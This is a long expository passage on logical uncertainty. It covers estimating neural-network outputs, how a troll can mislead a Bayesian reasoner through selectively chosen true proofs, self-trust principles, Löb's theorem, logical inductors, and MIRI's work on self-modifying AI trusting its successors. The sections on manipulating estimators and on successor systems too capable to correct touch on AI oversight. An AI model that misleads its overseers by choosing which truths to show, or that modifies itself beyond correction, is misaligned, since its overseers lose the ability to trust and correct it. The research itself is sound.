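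The main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. *A Mike's-Eye View* describes an algorithm that uses a network's weights to estimate its average output on normally distributed inputs, with less computation than sampling needs for the same accuracy. The algorithm calculates the averages, correlations and higher-order relationships among the neurons in one layer, uses them to calculate those in the next, and continues to the output. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents algorithms that make this estimate without any samples, with proofs and experiments.

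These results are about networks with random weights, and their accuracy is averaged over those weights. A trained network is not random, so an estimator would need advice about the structure training created. The Alignment Research Center researcher concedes that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

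Useful advice may also exist but be infeasible to find. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would reveal nothing useful. The group therefore hopes to record a network's structure as it forms during training.

The group accepts these difficulties because sampling is poor at finding rare failures. If a system does something disastrous once in a billion uses, a tester would need about a billion trials to expect to see it once. An estimator based on the system's structure might approximate that probability well without a single example of the failure.

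### Choosing which truths to show

The earlier twin prime example shows how a valid argument can mislead. Someone who hears only that x and x + 2 are both odd or both even will double her estimate to 12,494, which is further from the truth than her original estimate. She has made no mistake, but she hasn't heard the corresponding arguments about divisibility by other primes.

An arguer can do this deliberately. Suppose Y is the sum of 1,000 numbers, each +1 or −1, that are hard to compute and look like coin tosses. The estimate starts at 0. If 500 of the numbers are +1, the true sum is also 0, but an arguer can raise the estimate to 500 by computing only those 500, without making an error in any step.

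Selected arguments can mislead an estimator even when both sides present them. Take 300 numbers equal to +2 and 600 equal to −1, which sum to 0. Two debaters take turns, one revealing the +2s and the other the −1s. Each exchange raises the estimate by 1, to 300 after 300 exchanges. The estimate returns to 0 only when the second debater has revealed the remaining 300 numbers. Taking turns gives an advantage to the side whose evidence comes in larger pieces. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues gave versions with infinite sums in which the estimate never recovers. They also constructed a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but whose estimate an arguer could push back and forth between nearly −1 and nearly 1 forever.

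A sensible listener would ask how the arguer chose what to reveal. If she knew that he was showing her every +1 and nothing else, she would conclude that all the remaining numbers were −1. An estimator that receives only a list of arguments can't reason this way, because it has no information about where they came from. A proposal called surprise accounting penalizes each argument for the computations it presents, so a short explanation scores better than a long list of selected cases. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that this would help in a search for good arguments but would not stop bad ones from distorting the estimates.

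Christiano and colleagues set themselves a more modest goal. For each convincing informal argument that a quantity is about μ, there should be a formal version π such that

G(Y | Π) ≈ μ for every set of arguments Π that contains π.

For the twin primes, π would have to cover divisibility by every prime, and after that no further argument, however carefully chosen, should move the estimate far from 8,248. The goal is plausible only if selecting arguments causes lasting problems just for badly behaved quantities, such as the infinite sums. This seemed true to the researchers in 2022, but they admit that a subtler example affecting ordinary quantities would call the whole project into question.

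### How to mislead a Bayesian with theorems

Selection can be a problem even with proofs. A proof settles its conclusion regardless of who supplies it, but it is also evidence about other sentences, and someone can choose which proofs to present. Demski explores the consequences in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, where a troll is someone who manipulates a mathematician without telling her anything false.

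The mathematician is a fairly natural kind of Bayesian. A program computes her probabilities, which respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and are never 0 for a theorem. When she sees a proof, she updates by Bayes' theorem on the sentence it proves. A proof due mainly to Garrabrant shows how a troll can lower her probability for a sentence φ that she is unsure about.

1. The troll looks for a theorem ψ that she would consider at most 50% likely if φ were true. There must be one. Otherwise she would give every theorem more than 50% on the assumption that φ is true, and every refutable sentence less than 50%. A program could then use her probabilities to separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible.
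2. The troll proves to her that φ implies ψ. This is a theorem, because ψ is.
3. She rules out the possibility that φ is true and ψ is false. That removes at least half of the probability she had given to φ, and none of the probability she had given to not-φ.
4. The odds of φ have therefore fallen by at least half. Her new probabilities still meet the conditions, so the troll can find another theorem and do it again.

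If she starts at 50%, her probability for φ falls below 0.1% after ten rounds. The troll then raises it again by proving that not-φ implies various surprising theorems. Demski shows that the troll can repeat this forever with some sentences, so her probability for them can keep swinging between close to 0 and close to 1.

The mathematician's individual updates look reasonable. Demski compares them to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which the axiom of choice lets one divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. Many people trust the axiom a little less after hearing this. The troll deceives her by leaving out that not-φ also implies ψ, since ψ is a theorem. If he proved both implications, she would learn that ψ is true, and ψ might turn out to be irrelevant to φ.

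Updating on the fact that a sentence has a proof, rather than on the sentence itself, does not help much. Demski's main theorem covers this case and gives a similar result for a wide range of sentences. Logical inductors, which don't update by Bayes' theorem, avoid the endless swings because their probabilities always converge, though there is no set time by which they do.

### A prior that resists

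Eisenstat found a way to keep Bayes' theorem. His prior is the variant of Demski's random theories that checks each draw only for contradictions involving "and", "or" and "not". Demski explains in *An Untrollable Mathematician* that Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the order of the draws as the order in which the mathematician will hear about proofs. When she sees the tenth proof, she updates on the fact that the sentence it proves was the tenth draw, not just that it is true.

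This small change limits how far the troll can move her probability for φ. Let μ(φ) be the chance of drawing φ on any one attempt. However many theorems the troll has announced, the process could draw φ next unless those theorems rule it out, so the probability of φ stays at or above μ(φ) until something settles φ. Similarly, the process could draw not-φ next, so the probability stays at or below 1 − μ(not-φ). If both chances are 1 in 1,000, the troll can't move her outside the range from 0.1% to 99.9%.

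Her probabilities also converge. For any undecided φ, some large finite set contains nearly every sentence the process might draw before it draws φ or not-φ, apart from sentences the troll will eventually announce anyway. The sentences in that set have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so the troll eventually rules out every combination he ever will, and his later announcements hardly affect the probability of φ. The final probabilities depend on which theorems he eventually announces but not on their order. If he eventually announces every theorem, the final probabilities are fully coherent.

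The protection is much weaker for most sentences than the example suggests. The values of μ can add up to at most 1, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), Demski's account of the result, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a μ above 1%. For all the others, the bounds allow swings from 1% to 99%. These swings must eventually stop, but the result doesn't limit how long they can last. A troll who withholds some theorems forever can also influence where the probabilities settle.

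The mathematician also never recognizes the troll. She treats each announcement as a random draw, even after a thousand in a row have counted against φ. In a discussion at MIRI, someone compared her to a person estimating the colors in a ball pit without asking whether the balls she has seen were picked at random. A better reasoner would model how the other party chooses proofs and discount them accordingly, but Demski had not found a good way to formalize this. He also hoped for a Bayesian that only a troll with more computing power could mislead, though he thought such a result unlikely.

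Demski worries more about mathematicians who troll themselves than about hostile outsiders. Every reasoner has to decide which proofs to look for next. One that suspects φ is false might keep deriving strange consequences of φ without ever checking whether not-φ has the same ones. It would become steadily more confident that φ is false, even though every theorem it relied on was true.

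## Knowing and trusting one's own beliefs

A reasoner that can mislead itself through its choice of proofs has to decide how far to rely on its own judgment. Suppose it gives 50% to the claim that some late digit of π is even, and it will spend the night working on the question. We could ask for any of the following:

- introspection: it knows that it now gives the claim 50%;
- no expected change: if it averages the probabilities it might have tomorrow, weighting each by how likely it thinks that probability is, the result is 50%;
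- self-trust: supposing that it will give the claim 80% tomorrow, it thinks the claim is about 80% likely.

A reasoner can have introspection and expect its probabilities not to change on average, but still lack self-trust. Suppose it expects to toss a coin overnight. If the coin lands heads, it will become certain that the digit is even, and if the coin lands tails, it will become certain that the digit is odd. It may know exactly that its present probability for "even" is 0.5. Its expected probability for tomorrow is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so it expects no change. But it has no reason to trust tomorrow's certainty, because the coin has nothing to do with the digit.

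### Believing what one will believe

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a strict form of self-trust in 1984, under the name Reflection:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) = p) = p.

A person should now give φ probability p on the supposition that she will later give it probability p. Her present probability is an average of these conditional probabilities, so reflection implies that her expected later probability equals her present one.

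William Talbott objected to Reflection in 1991 on the grounds that people forget. Someone who ate spaghetti last night is almost certain of it today. A year from now she will have forgotten the meal, and if she eats spaghetti one night in ten, she will assign a probability of 10% to having eaten it that night. If she foresees this, Reflection requires her to lower her probability to 10% now, even though she still remembers the meal. In a case David Christensen published the same year, a drug convinces people that they can fly. Someone who knows she is about to take it should not conclude that she will probably be able to fly.

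Van Fraassen supported Reflection with a betting argument, which also applies to the pill. Suppose she assigns a 1% probability to being able to fly and will assign 99% tomorrow, when she is drugged. A bookmaker can buy from her today, for 1 cent, a ticket that pays $1 if she can fly, and sell it back to her tomorrow for 99 cents. She loses 98 cents whether or not she can fly. But she should prevent this loss by hiding her wallet, not by changing her beliefs today. The bookmaker could make the same profit by buying the ticket from a sober person and selling it to her drugged friend, and nobody would blame the sober person's beliefs for that.

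One repair is to apply Reflection only to probabilities that are a correct response to at least as much evidence as one has now, which excludes both forgetting and the pill. Dorst (2016) argues in *Evidence* that the principle is still too strong. In his example, three engineers share complicated evidence about whether a plane is safe, and they know that at least one of them has assessed it correctly. Lois is 50% confident that the plane is safe and Hiedi is 90% confident. Mil leans towards Lois's reading of the evidence but respects Hiedi's expertise, so she settles on 70%.

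Now suppose Mil learns that 70% was the correct response to the evidence. Reflection requires her to stay at 70%. But she has also learned that Hiedi, whose opinion had raised her confidence, was wrong, so she should drop to about 60%. These figures are consistent if, for example, she initially gave 40% to Hiedi being right, 20% to Lois and 40% to herself, since 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.7.

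Dorst traces the problem to a theorem that Dov Samet published in 1997. In any model with finitely many possibilities, Reflection requires a person to be certain that whatever probability her evidence supports, it also supports certainty that this probability is the right one. This rules out reasonable doubt about whether one has reasoned well, which a limited reasoner often has.

Adam Elga suggested a replacement in 2013. Learning which probabilities are correct is itself new information, so one should let those probabilities take it into account before adopting them. If π is a possible set of correct probabilities, then

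P(φ | π is correct) = π(φ | π is correct).

This gives Mil her 60%. Dorst objects that it also permits absurd cases. In one, a clock has an hour hand, twelve possible positions and no numerals. Someone sets the hand at random, and a passer-by glances at it. Suppose the glance only narrows the hand's position to the true one and its two neighbors, and supports giving each a probability of 1/3. If the hand points to 2, she gives 1/3 each to 1, 2 and 3, so she is 2/3 confident that the number is odd, when it is even. The same happens at all twelve positions, so the glance always favors the wrong answer, and she can know this in advance. Elga's principle permits this because anyone who learned exactly which probabilities the glance supports could work out where the hand is.

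Dorst's own principle, Trust, replaces "exactly" with "at least". In its simplest form,

P(φ | the evidence makes φ at least t likely) ≥ t.

The full version requires the same after one learns any further fact. The clock example violates it, because "odd" has probability 0 given that the glance makes it 2/3 likely. Mil can satisfy the simple form. If the correct probability is at least 70%, then either she or Hiedi is right, and with the figures above the plane is safe with probability (0.36 + 0.24)/0.8 = 75%. This principle seems the most sensible of the three, since it requires her to treat good evidence as a guide but not to know exactly what it supports.

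### A sentence about its own probability

It is also logically impossible for a coherent reasoner to know all its own probabilities exactly. Gödel's method yields a sentence λ that is true if and only if the reasoner gives it a probability below 1/2. Suppose the reasoner does know all its probabilities exactly. If it gives λ less than 1/2, it knows this, so it is certain that λ is true and must give it probability 1, which is a contradiction. If it gives λ 1/2 or more, it is certain that λ is false and must give it probability 0, which is also a contradiction.

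Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-referential probability*, connects sentences like λ to ordinary situations in which someone's confidence affects whether she turns out to be right. For example, a student might pass an exam only if she worries enough about failing that she revises for it. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational person should suspend judgment about such sentences. A reasoner that has to assign a probability to every sentence can't do that, so it needs another response.

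A reasoner cannot consistently take it as an axiom that it knows its own probabilities, even if the axiom covers only its certainties. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) start from a few basic laws of probability and a rule that anything the axioms prove has probability 1. They derive a contradiction when they add the principle that if P(φ) = 1, the reasoner is certain that P(φ) = 1.

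1. Take a sentence μ that is true if and only if P(μ) is not 1. The axioms prove "if P(μ) = 1, then μ is false", so this conditional has probability 1.
2. Suppose P(μ) = 1. By the new principle, the reasoner is certain that P(μ) = 1. By step 1, it is then certain that μ is false, so P(μ) = 0. This is impossible, so P(μ) is not 1.
3. Step 2 is a proof of μ. By the rule about proofs, P(μ) = 1, which contradicts step 2.

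The converse principle, that a reasoner who is certain of being certain of φ is also certain of φ, causes no contradiction. The problem in step 3 arises because the original principle is an axiom, which makes everything derived from it certain too. The proof therefore leaves open the possibility that a reasoner does in fact know all its certainties.

### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

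Proof has a similar limit, which Martin Löb established in 1955. Let T be a consistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic, that can describe its own proofs. One would like T to prove, for each sentence φ, that if T proves φ then φ is true. Löb's theorem, which *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies to systems that verify themselves, rules this out in nearly every case:

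if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ.

The proof uses another self-referential sentence.

1. Build a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".
2. Consider what would follow if T proved ψ. T would then prove "if T proves ψ, then φ". It would also prove "T proves ψ", because checking a proof is a finite calculation. Together these would give a proof of φ. The argument itself fits inside T, so T proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
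3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combined with step 2, this gives a proof in T of "if T proves ψ, then φ".
4. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. T therefore also proves "T proves ψ", and by step 3 it proves φ.

Peano arithmetic can prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it proves the conjecture itself. Replacing the conjecture with "0 = 1" gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Peano arithmetic, because "if Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

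The theorem doesn't make the proofs any less sound. Given a particular proof of φ, T can derive φ. But T lacks a general endorsement of proofs that nobody has seen yet, which is awkward for an agent that wants to build another agent and rely on its proofs.

Requiring a theory to prove only that its theorems have probability 1, rather than that they are true, does not help by itself. Cieśliński and colleagues adopt a rule that gives every theorem probability 1, but they show that no consistent theory containing their axioms can prove the general statement that all its theorems have probability 1.

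### Reflection with a tiny margin

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define its own truth, because if it could, it could also express a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true. One response is to leave some sentences neither true nor false, but this can leave many useful sentences without a truth value along with the paradoxical ones.

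In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried probabilities instead, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), which announced the work, presents it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A language can't contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol for its own probability function, provided that the function describes its own values only to within a tiny margin of error.

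The exact version of the idea would require, for all fractions a and b, that

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why this fails. Let G be true if and only if P(G) < 1. If P(G) is below 1, P is certain of that, hence certain of G, so P(G) is 1 after all. If P(G) is 1, then P is certain that P(G) is below 1, and the exact version requires this to be so. Christiano and his coauthors therefore keep only one direction:

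if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

A function that assigns 70% to φ must assign 100% to the claim that its probability for φ lies between 69.999% and 70.001%, and the same holds for every narrower range around 70%. It need not assign 100% to the claim that the probability is exactly 70%.

This is enough to handle λ. If P(λ) were 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to P(λ) being below 1/2, and so to λ, which contradicts the value 0.3. If P(λ) were 0.7, P would assign probability 0 to λ, which is also a contradiction. So P(λ) must be exactly 1/2. P then assigns probability 1 to P(λ) being within any given distance of 1/2, but only 50% to it being just below 1/2.

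The proof that such a function exists is a search for one that gives probability 1 to certain true claims about its own values. For any coherent function P′ that gives the axioms probability 1, let f(P′) be the set of coherent functions that give probability 1 to the axioms and to every claim of the form "P(φ) is between a and b" that is true when the symbol P stands for P′. A function P that belongs to its own set f(P) satisfies the scheme.

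Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a relative of the Brouwer theorem that supplies a logical inductor's prices, guarantees that some function belongs to its own set. A graph can show the argument for λ alone, with the probability that P′ gives λ on the horizontal axis and the values allowed by f(P′) on the vertical axis. To the left of 1/2 the only allowed value is 1, and to the right it is 0. At 1/2, members of f(P′) may be uncertain which side of 1/2 the probability P′ gives λ is on, so every value from 0 to 1 is allowed. The graph therefore has a vertical line at 1/2, which crosses the diagonal along which the two probabilities are equal. Exact self-knowledge would allow only the value 0 at 1/2, so the graph would jump over the diagonal without touching it.

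### Where probabilistic reflection falls short

The fixed-point argument shows that the function exists but not how to compute it, as Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledged at the time. *A limit computable self reflective distribution* reports a later construction, found with Sam Eisenstat, that a program can approach in the limit. The program's estimates converge on the right probabilities, but there may be no way to tell how close they are.

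A stranger defect concerns the sentence G, which is true if and only if P(G) < 1. The scheme rules out any value below 1, so P(G) = 1. P therefore assigns probability 1 to the false statement that P(G) < 1. It also assigns probability 1 to P(G) > 0.9, P(G) > 0.99, and so on. No ordinary number is below 1 but above all of these bounds. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* concludes that P gives no weight to theories that describe only the ordinary numbers. All its weight is on theories that also include infinitely large numbers, like those that caused trouble for Gaifman's condition. The post traces this to countable additivity, which extends the addition law to infinitely many mutually exclusive cases, and shows that a measure without that property can avoid the problem.

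For self-trust, the most serious weakness is that P cannot endorse the principle it obeys. If P were certain of the general statement of its own reflection scheme, a contradiction would follow. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* strengthens this result by showing that a coherent function that satisfies the scheme must give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and obeys a corresponding principle stated in its own language. The researchers had hoped to start with a small positive probability and strengthen the reasoner's self-knowledge by repeatedly conditioning on the principle, but this cannot work when the starting probability is 0.

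A weaker principle requires only that the function's expected value for its own estimate be right, which allows overestimates and underestimates as long as they cancel out. *We prove the existence of a probability distribution over a theory T* offers a proof that a distribution can satisfy this principle and know that it does, but notes that nobody had yet vetted the argument.

### How a logical inductor sees itself

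A logical inductor is computable, so Peano arithmetic can describe its probabilities on each day. The inductor can therefore assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns to do this accurately, within a margin of error that shrinks over time.

Let a fast program list sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, and choose a range from aₙ to bₙ for each day, possibly depending on the prices. Choose also a margin δₙ that shrinks to 0. If Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the range by more than δₙ, then the probability

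Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ")

is close to 1, and if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside by at least δₙ, it is close to 0. The error in both cases shrinks to zero. The proof idea resembles the one for timely learning, since a trader can see the day's price of φₙ and so can tell whether the claim about that price is true. The margin is necessary because a trader's orders must change continuously.

This continuity also handles the self-referential sentences. For each day n, let χₙ be true if and only if Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues show that Pₙ(χₙ) approaches 0.8. If the price were clearly below 0.8, χₙ would be true and traders would buy it. If the price were clearly above 0.8, χₙ would be false and traders would sell it. The market settles at a price so close to 0.8 that no fast trader can profit from guessing whether it is above or below.

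*Logical Induction* illustrates this with a friend who has a precise brain scanner and asks how confident you are that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will be less than 80% confident of this very claim. Being confident in either answer makes that answer wrong, so your confidence is driven towards 80%. Unlike the 2013 function, the inductor outputs a definite fraction each day, so every χₙ is either true or false, and computing the price precisely enough settles which. The share of true sentences among the first n comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often.

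An inductor over Peano arithmetic can also judge whether its own axioms are consistent, within the limits that Gödel set. Suppose they are consistent, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. Then the inductor's probability on day n that the axioms yield no contradiction in a proof of up to f(n) symbols approaches 1. The same holds for stronger consistent theories, including the usual axioms of set theory if they are consistent. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction could do as well. But the inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories quickly. If a fast program lists such theories, the inductor's probability on day n that the nth is consistent approaches 0, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long for anyone to have found. Non-dogmatism prevents the inductor from ever becoming certain that Peano arithmetic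 is consistent for proofs of every length.

### From no expected change to self-trust

Let f(n) be some later day, such as 2n or 2ⁿ, and let Eₙ be the inductor's expected value on day n. It computes this from its probabilities for claims such as "the quantity is above 0.6". The theorem about expected change is

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)),

where the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. Suppose φₙ costs 50 cents today, but the inductor expects it to cost 70 cents on day f(n). A trader can buy φₙ for 50 cents and sell, for 70 cents, a bundle of shares that pays out whatever the price turns out to be. On day f(n) it sells φₙ at that price, which covers what it owes on the bundle, and keeps 20 cents.

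The coin-tossing reasoner would pass this test, since its expected probability for tomorrow equals its present one. Garrabrant and colleagues rule it out with a stronger version that multiplies both sides by a weight that may depend on the later prices. The two sides must therefore agree on average even among the cases in which the inductor ends up confident. This condition serves the same purpose as requiring an estimator's errors to be unrelated to the information it already has.

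Self-trust follows from the stronger version. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Let Sₙ be a soft indicator that the later probability exceeds some threshold pₙ. It is 0 if P_f(n)(φₙ) is at most pₙ, rises steadily to 1 over a margin δₙ above the threshold, and stays at 1 beyond that. Then

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Sₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Sₙ),

where ≳ allows a shortfall that shrinks to zero. In words, among the cases in which the inductor will later give φₙ more than pₙ, it now expects φₙ to be true at least a share pₙ of the time. This has nearly the same form as Dorst's simple version of Trust.

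Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the inductor currently assigns φₙ a probability of only 30%. Suppose it also assigns a 25% chance to that probability rising well above 80% after further computation, and no chance to it ending up in the margin just above the threshold. The right-hand side is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so at least 20 of the 30 percentage points must come from cases in which the later probability is above 80%. The inductor therefore assigns φₙ a probability of at least 0.2/0.25 = 80% conditional on its later probability exceeding 80%, even though its current unconditional probability is only 30%.

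The soft threshold matters when the sentence is about the later probability itself. Let φₙ be true if and only if P_f(n)(φₙ) < 0.8. The inductor expects its later probability to be extremely close to 0.8, and assigns about 20% probability to its being at least 0.8, in which case φₙ is false. With a sharp threshold that fully counted every value of at least 0.8, the left-hand side would be 0 and the right-hand side 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the inequality would fail. It should fail, because a reasoner that knows how φₙ is defined should not trust its later self about it.

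With the soft threshold and a margin of 0.01, a later probability of 0.8001 counts as only one hundredth of a case. Both sides of the inequality are then close to 0, so it holds. If we lower the threshold to 0.78, nearly every case counts in full, φₙ is true in about 80% of them, and the inequality holds again. The inductor can therefore trust its later beliefs in general while recognizing that it has information, not reflected in those beliefs, about which side of 0.8 they fall on.

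Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of trust, because the inductor only gives a high probability to its confident beliefs being true and never proves that they are. This improves on the 2013 result, where the function obeyed a reflection principle but had to give probability 0 to a corresponding statement about itself.

### Trusting the final answer

The theorem covers an inductor's trust in its own probabilities on any computable later day, but not in the limiting probability P∞(φ), which no program can compute. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asks whether some logical inductor over Peano arithmetic could also trust its limiting probabilities. For every sentence φ, Peano arithmetic would have to prove that P∞(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1, and Eₙ(P∞(φ)) would have to approach Pₙ(φ).

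The first half is easy to arrange with a trick. We can add a clause to the usual algorithm that sets all probabilities to 0 forever if the axioms turn out to be inconsistent. If they are consistent, the clause never takes effect, but it lets Peano arithmetic prove that the limit exists in either case.

With this trick, the second half fails. The probability of a trivial truth such as "if φ then φ" approaches 1. But the inductor expects the limit to be 1 if the axioms are consistent and 0 if they are not, so its expected value for the limit approaches its probability that they are consistent. If that probability is 90%, the inductor gives the sentence a probability near 1 today, while its expected value for the sentence's final probability is 0.9. A reader proposed a different construction in the comments, in which the deductive process switches to some other consistent set of sentences if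 it ever meets a contradiction, but then found a false step in the proof.

### What self-trust is worth to others

Like the other guarantees for logical inductors, the self-trust theorem doesn't specify when the inductor will begin to trust itself, and it doesn't ensure that the inductor will do so on any particular question.

The theorem does not cover memory loss or the pill. It is about the probabilities that a certain program would compute on day f(n), using a deductive process that never withdraws a theorem, so nothing in its setting corresponds to forgetting. If someone damages the computer running the program, the numbers on the screen are no longer P_f(n), and the theorem gives no reason to trust them. A designer worried about tampering would have to model the machine as well as the mathematics.

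A reasoner's trust in itself is also poor evidence to an outsider that it is reliable. Imagine a reasoner that assigns 90% probability to each late digit of π being a 7 and expects to go on doing so. Its probability today, conditional on being more than 80% confident tomorrow, is still 90%, so it satisfies the inequality. If the digits behave as mathematicians expect, it is wrong nine times out of ten. The inequality compares the reasoner's beliefs only with each other, not with the facts. For a logical inductor, an outsider can rely on a proof that it meets the criterion and on the theorems about calibration and learning patterns, which relate its beliefs to the facts.

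Finally, the theorem covers only later probabilities from the same sequence. The trade that enforces it depends on reselling φₙ at the later price, and nobody in the market can trade at another program's probabilities. This limit applies even when the other program is a logical inductor that differs only in the order in which it lists its traders. An inductor can still learn how often another program's confident claims are true if the answers arrive soon enough. Until they do, the self-trust theorem does not justify deferring to that program, even if it is well designed.

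## Trusting a successor's judgement in self-improvement

A system that redesigns itself has to decide whether to defer to another program. Soares and Fallenstein think this decision could matter a great deal, because people may create superintelligence indirectly, by building a less capable system that then creates, or turns itself into, something much smarter. In *Vingean Reflection*, a report that MIRI released in January 2015, Fallenstein and Soares ask how the first system could reason reliably about later versions far more intelligent than itself.

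Their argument connects this problem to logical uncertainty:

1. The result of self-improvement depends on how well the first system judges its successor.
2. The first system cannot work out everything that a smarter successor will do.
3. It must therefore rely on general properties of the successor's reasoning.
4. Its judgment of those properties is logically uncertain.
5. It therefore needs reliable ways of reasoning under logical uncertainty, and its designers need criteria for telling which ways are reliable.

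The worry is that a successor could inherit a mistake and be too capable for anyone to correct. Soares and Fallenstein say the system's impact would depend entirely on the original agent's reasoning about its modifications, which is true only if nobody else examines the successor before it runs. AI systems already take some part in developing their successors. Anthropic's system card for its 2026 models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, mentions "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development", though this is the company's own assessment.

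The Vingean principle holds that a system can't predict exactly what a smarter successor will do. It is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. If the first system could check what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be any smarter. Other kinds of prediction are still possible. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves, but she can predict that it will beat her, because she knows something about how it chooses them. Reasoning about a smarter agent in this way is called Vingean reflection.

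Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an AI that serves as a general. Programmers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. The general has to run an entire war and will think of strategies that nobody anticipated, so anyone relying on it has to understand how it chooses among strategies.

A system's judgement of its successor is logically uncertain because the system has the successor's source code but can't work out everything the code implies, like the onlooker who has the box's blueprints.

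The step from there to formal criteria is the easiest to dispute. Soares and Fallenstein admit that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about successors, without a special theory. They want to study the case separately because human designers make mistakes, and a mistake here could be extremely harmful.

### A parent that acts only on proofs

Engineers often use formal logic when they need very high reliability, as with autopilot software. Soares and Fallenstein expect that a careful agent might use it similarly before a dangerous self-modification, so they treat formal proof as a good starting point. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already studied self-modification based on formal proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property "tiles" if each generation passes it on to the next, like a pattern repeated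 from tile to tile.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes a test case in which an operating system can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. The current version is the parent, and the proposed new version is the child. Suppose both use the same theory T, and each takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe, meaning that the file will survive it. If it finds no proof, it shuts down, which leaves the file intact. The only difference is that the child is better at finding proofs.

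One would expect the parent to approve the child easily, since they follow the same rule. But consider what it has to prove.

1. By reading the child's code, the parent can prove that the child will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
2. To conclude that the child's actions will be safe, the parent also needs "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", for every b the child might choose.
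3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement about a particular b only if T already proves that b is safe.
4. If T proved the statement for every b, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including erasing the disk. T also proves that erasing the disk is unsafe, so T would be inconsistent.

A parent with a consistent theory therefore can't approve the child by this argument, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. If the child had only a few possible actions, the parent could still prove that each one is safe. But it would then be working out the child's behavior in advance, which it can't do for a smarter successor under the Vingean principle.

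### Ever weaker descendants

The simplest repair gives the parent a stronger theory than the child. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms saying that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₁ can approve a child that uses T₀, because the missing statement is now an axiom, but it can't approve a child that uses T₁ itself.

Each generation therefore has to use a weaker theory than the one before. If the first system uses T₁₀₀, its child can use T₉₉ and its grandchild T₉₈. The hundredth descendant uses T₀ and can't approve another system like itself. The descendants can also prove less. For example, T₁ proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but T₀ doesn't. So a descendant might find proofs much faster than its ancestors but be unable to prove some of their theorems.

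Starting with an endless chain of theories doesn't solve the problem. Logicians have shown that no program can list an infinite sequence of consistent theories extending Peano arithmetic in which each theory proves the next one consistent.

A long finite chain may still be useful. Fallenstein and Kumar built one in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), using a logic that engineers already use to check proofs by computer. To support n rounds of replacement, they assume there are n nested inaccessible cardinals, infinite sets so large that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove they exist. Assuming n + 1 of these cardinals is enough to show that any statement that follows from n of them is true.

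An external reviewer for Open Philanthropy considered this the first demonstration of an arbitrarily deep tower of this kind in a general-purpose, computer-checked logic. The reviewer noted that the paper did not apply it to any actual self-updating program, and that a working proof checker inside the logic was apparently still missing. Soares (2016) agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* and reported slow progress on a follow-up. He added that MIRI wanted to encourage people who verify software to develop tools for systems that change themselves, and did not intend to build AI systems out of theorem provers.

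### Trust that expires

Parametric polymorphism, which one of the foundation's own reviewers called "one of the more satisfying approaches", lets parent and child use the same theory. The parent gives the child's proofs slightly less credit than its own. In a simple version, a theory S extends Peano arithmetic with a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. For every property φ, it also has the axiom

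if κ > 0 and S proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Parent and child now take an action only if S proves that the file will then be safe for the next κ steps. The parent can approve the child as follows.

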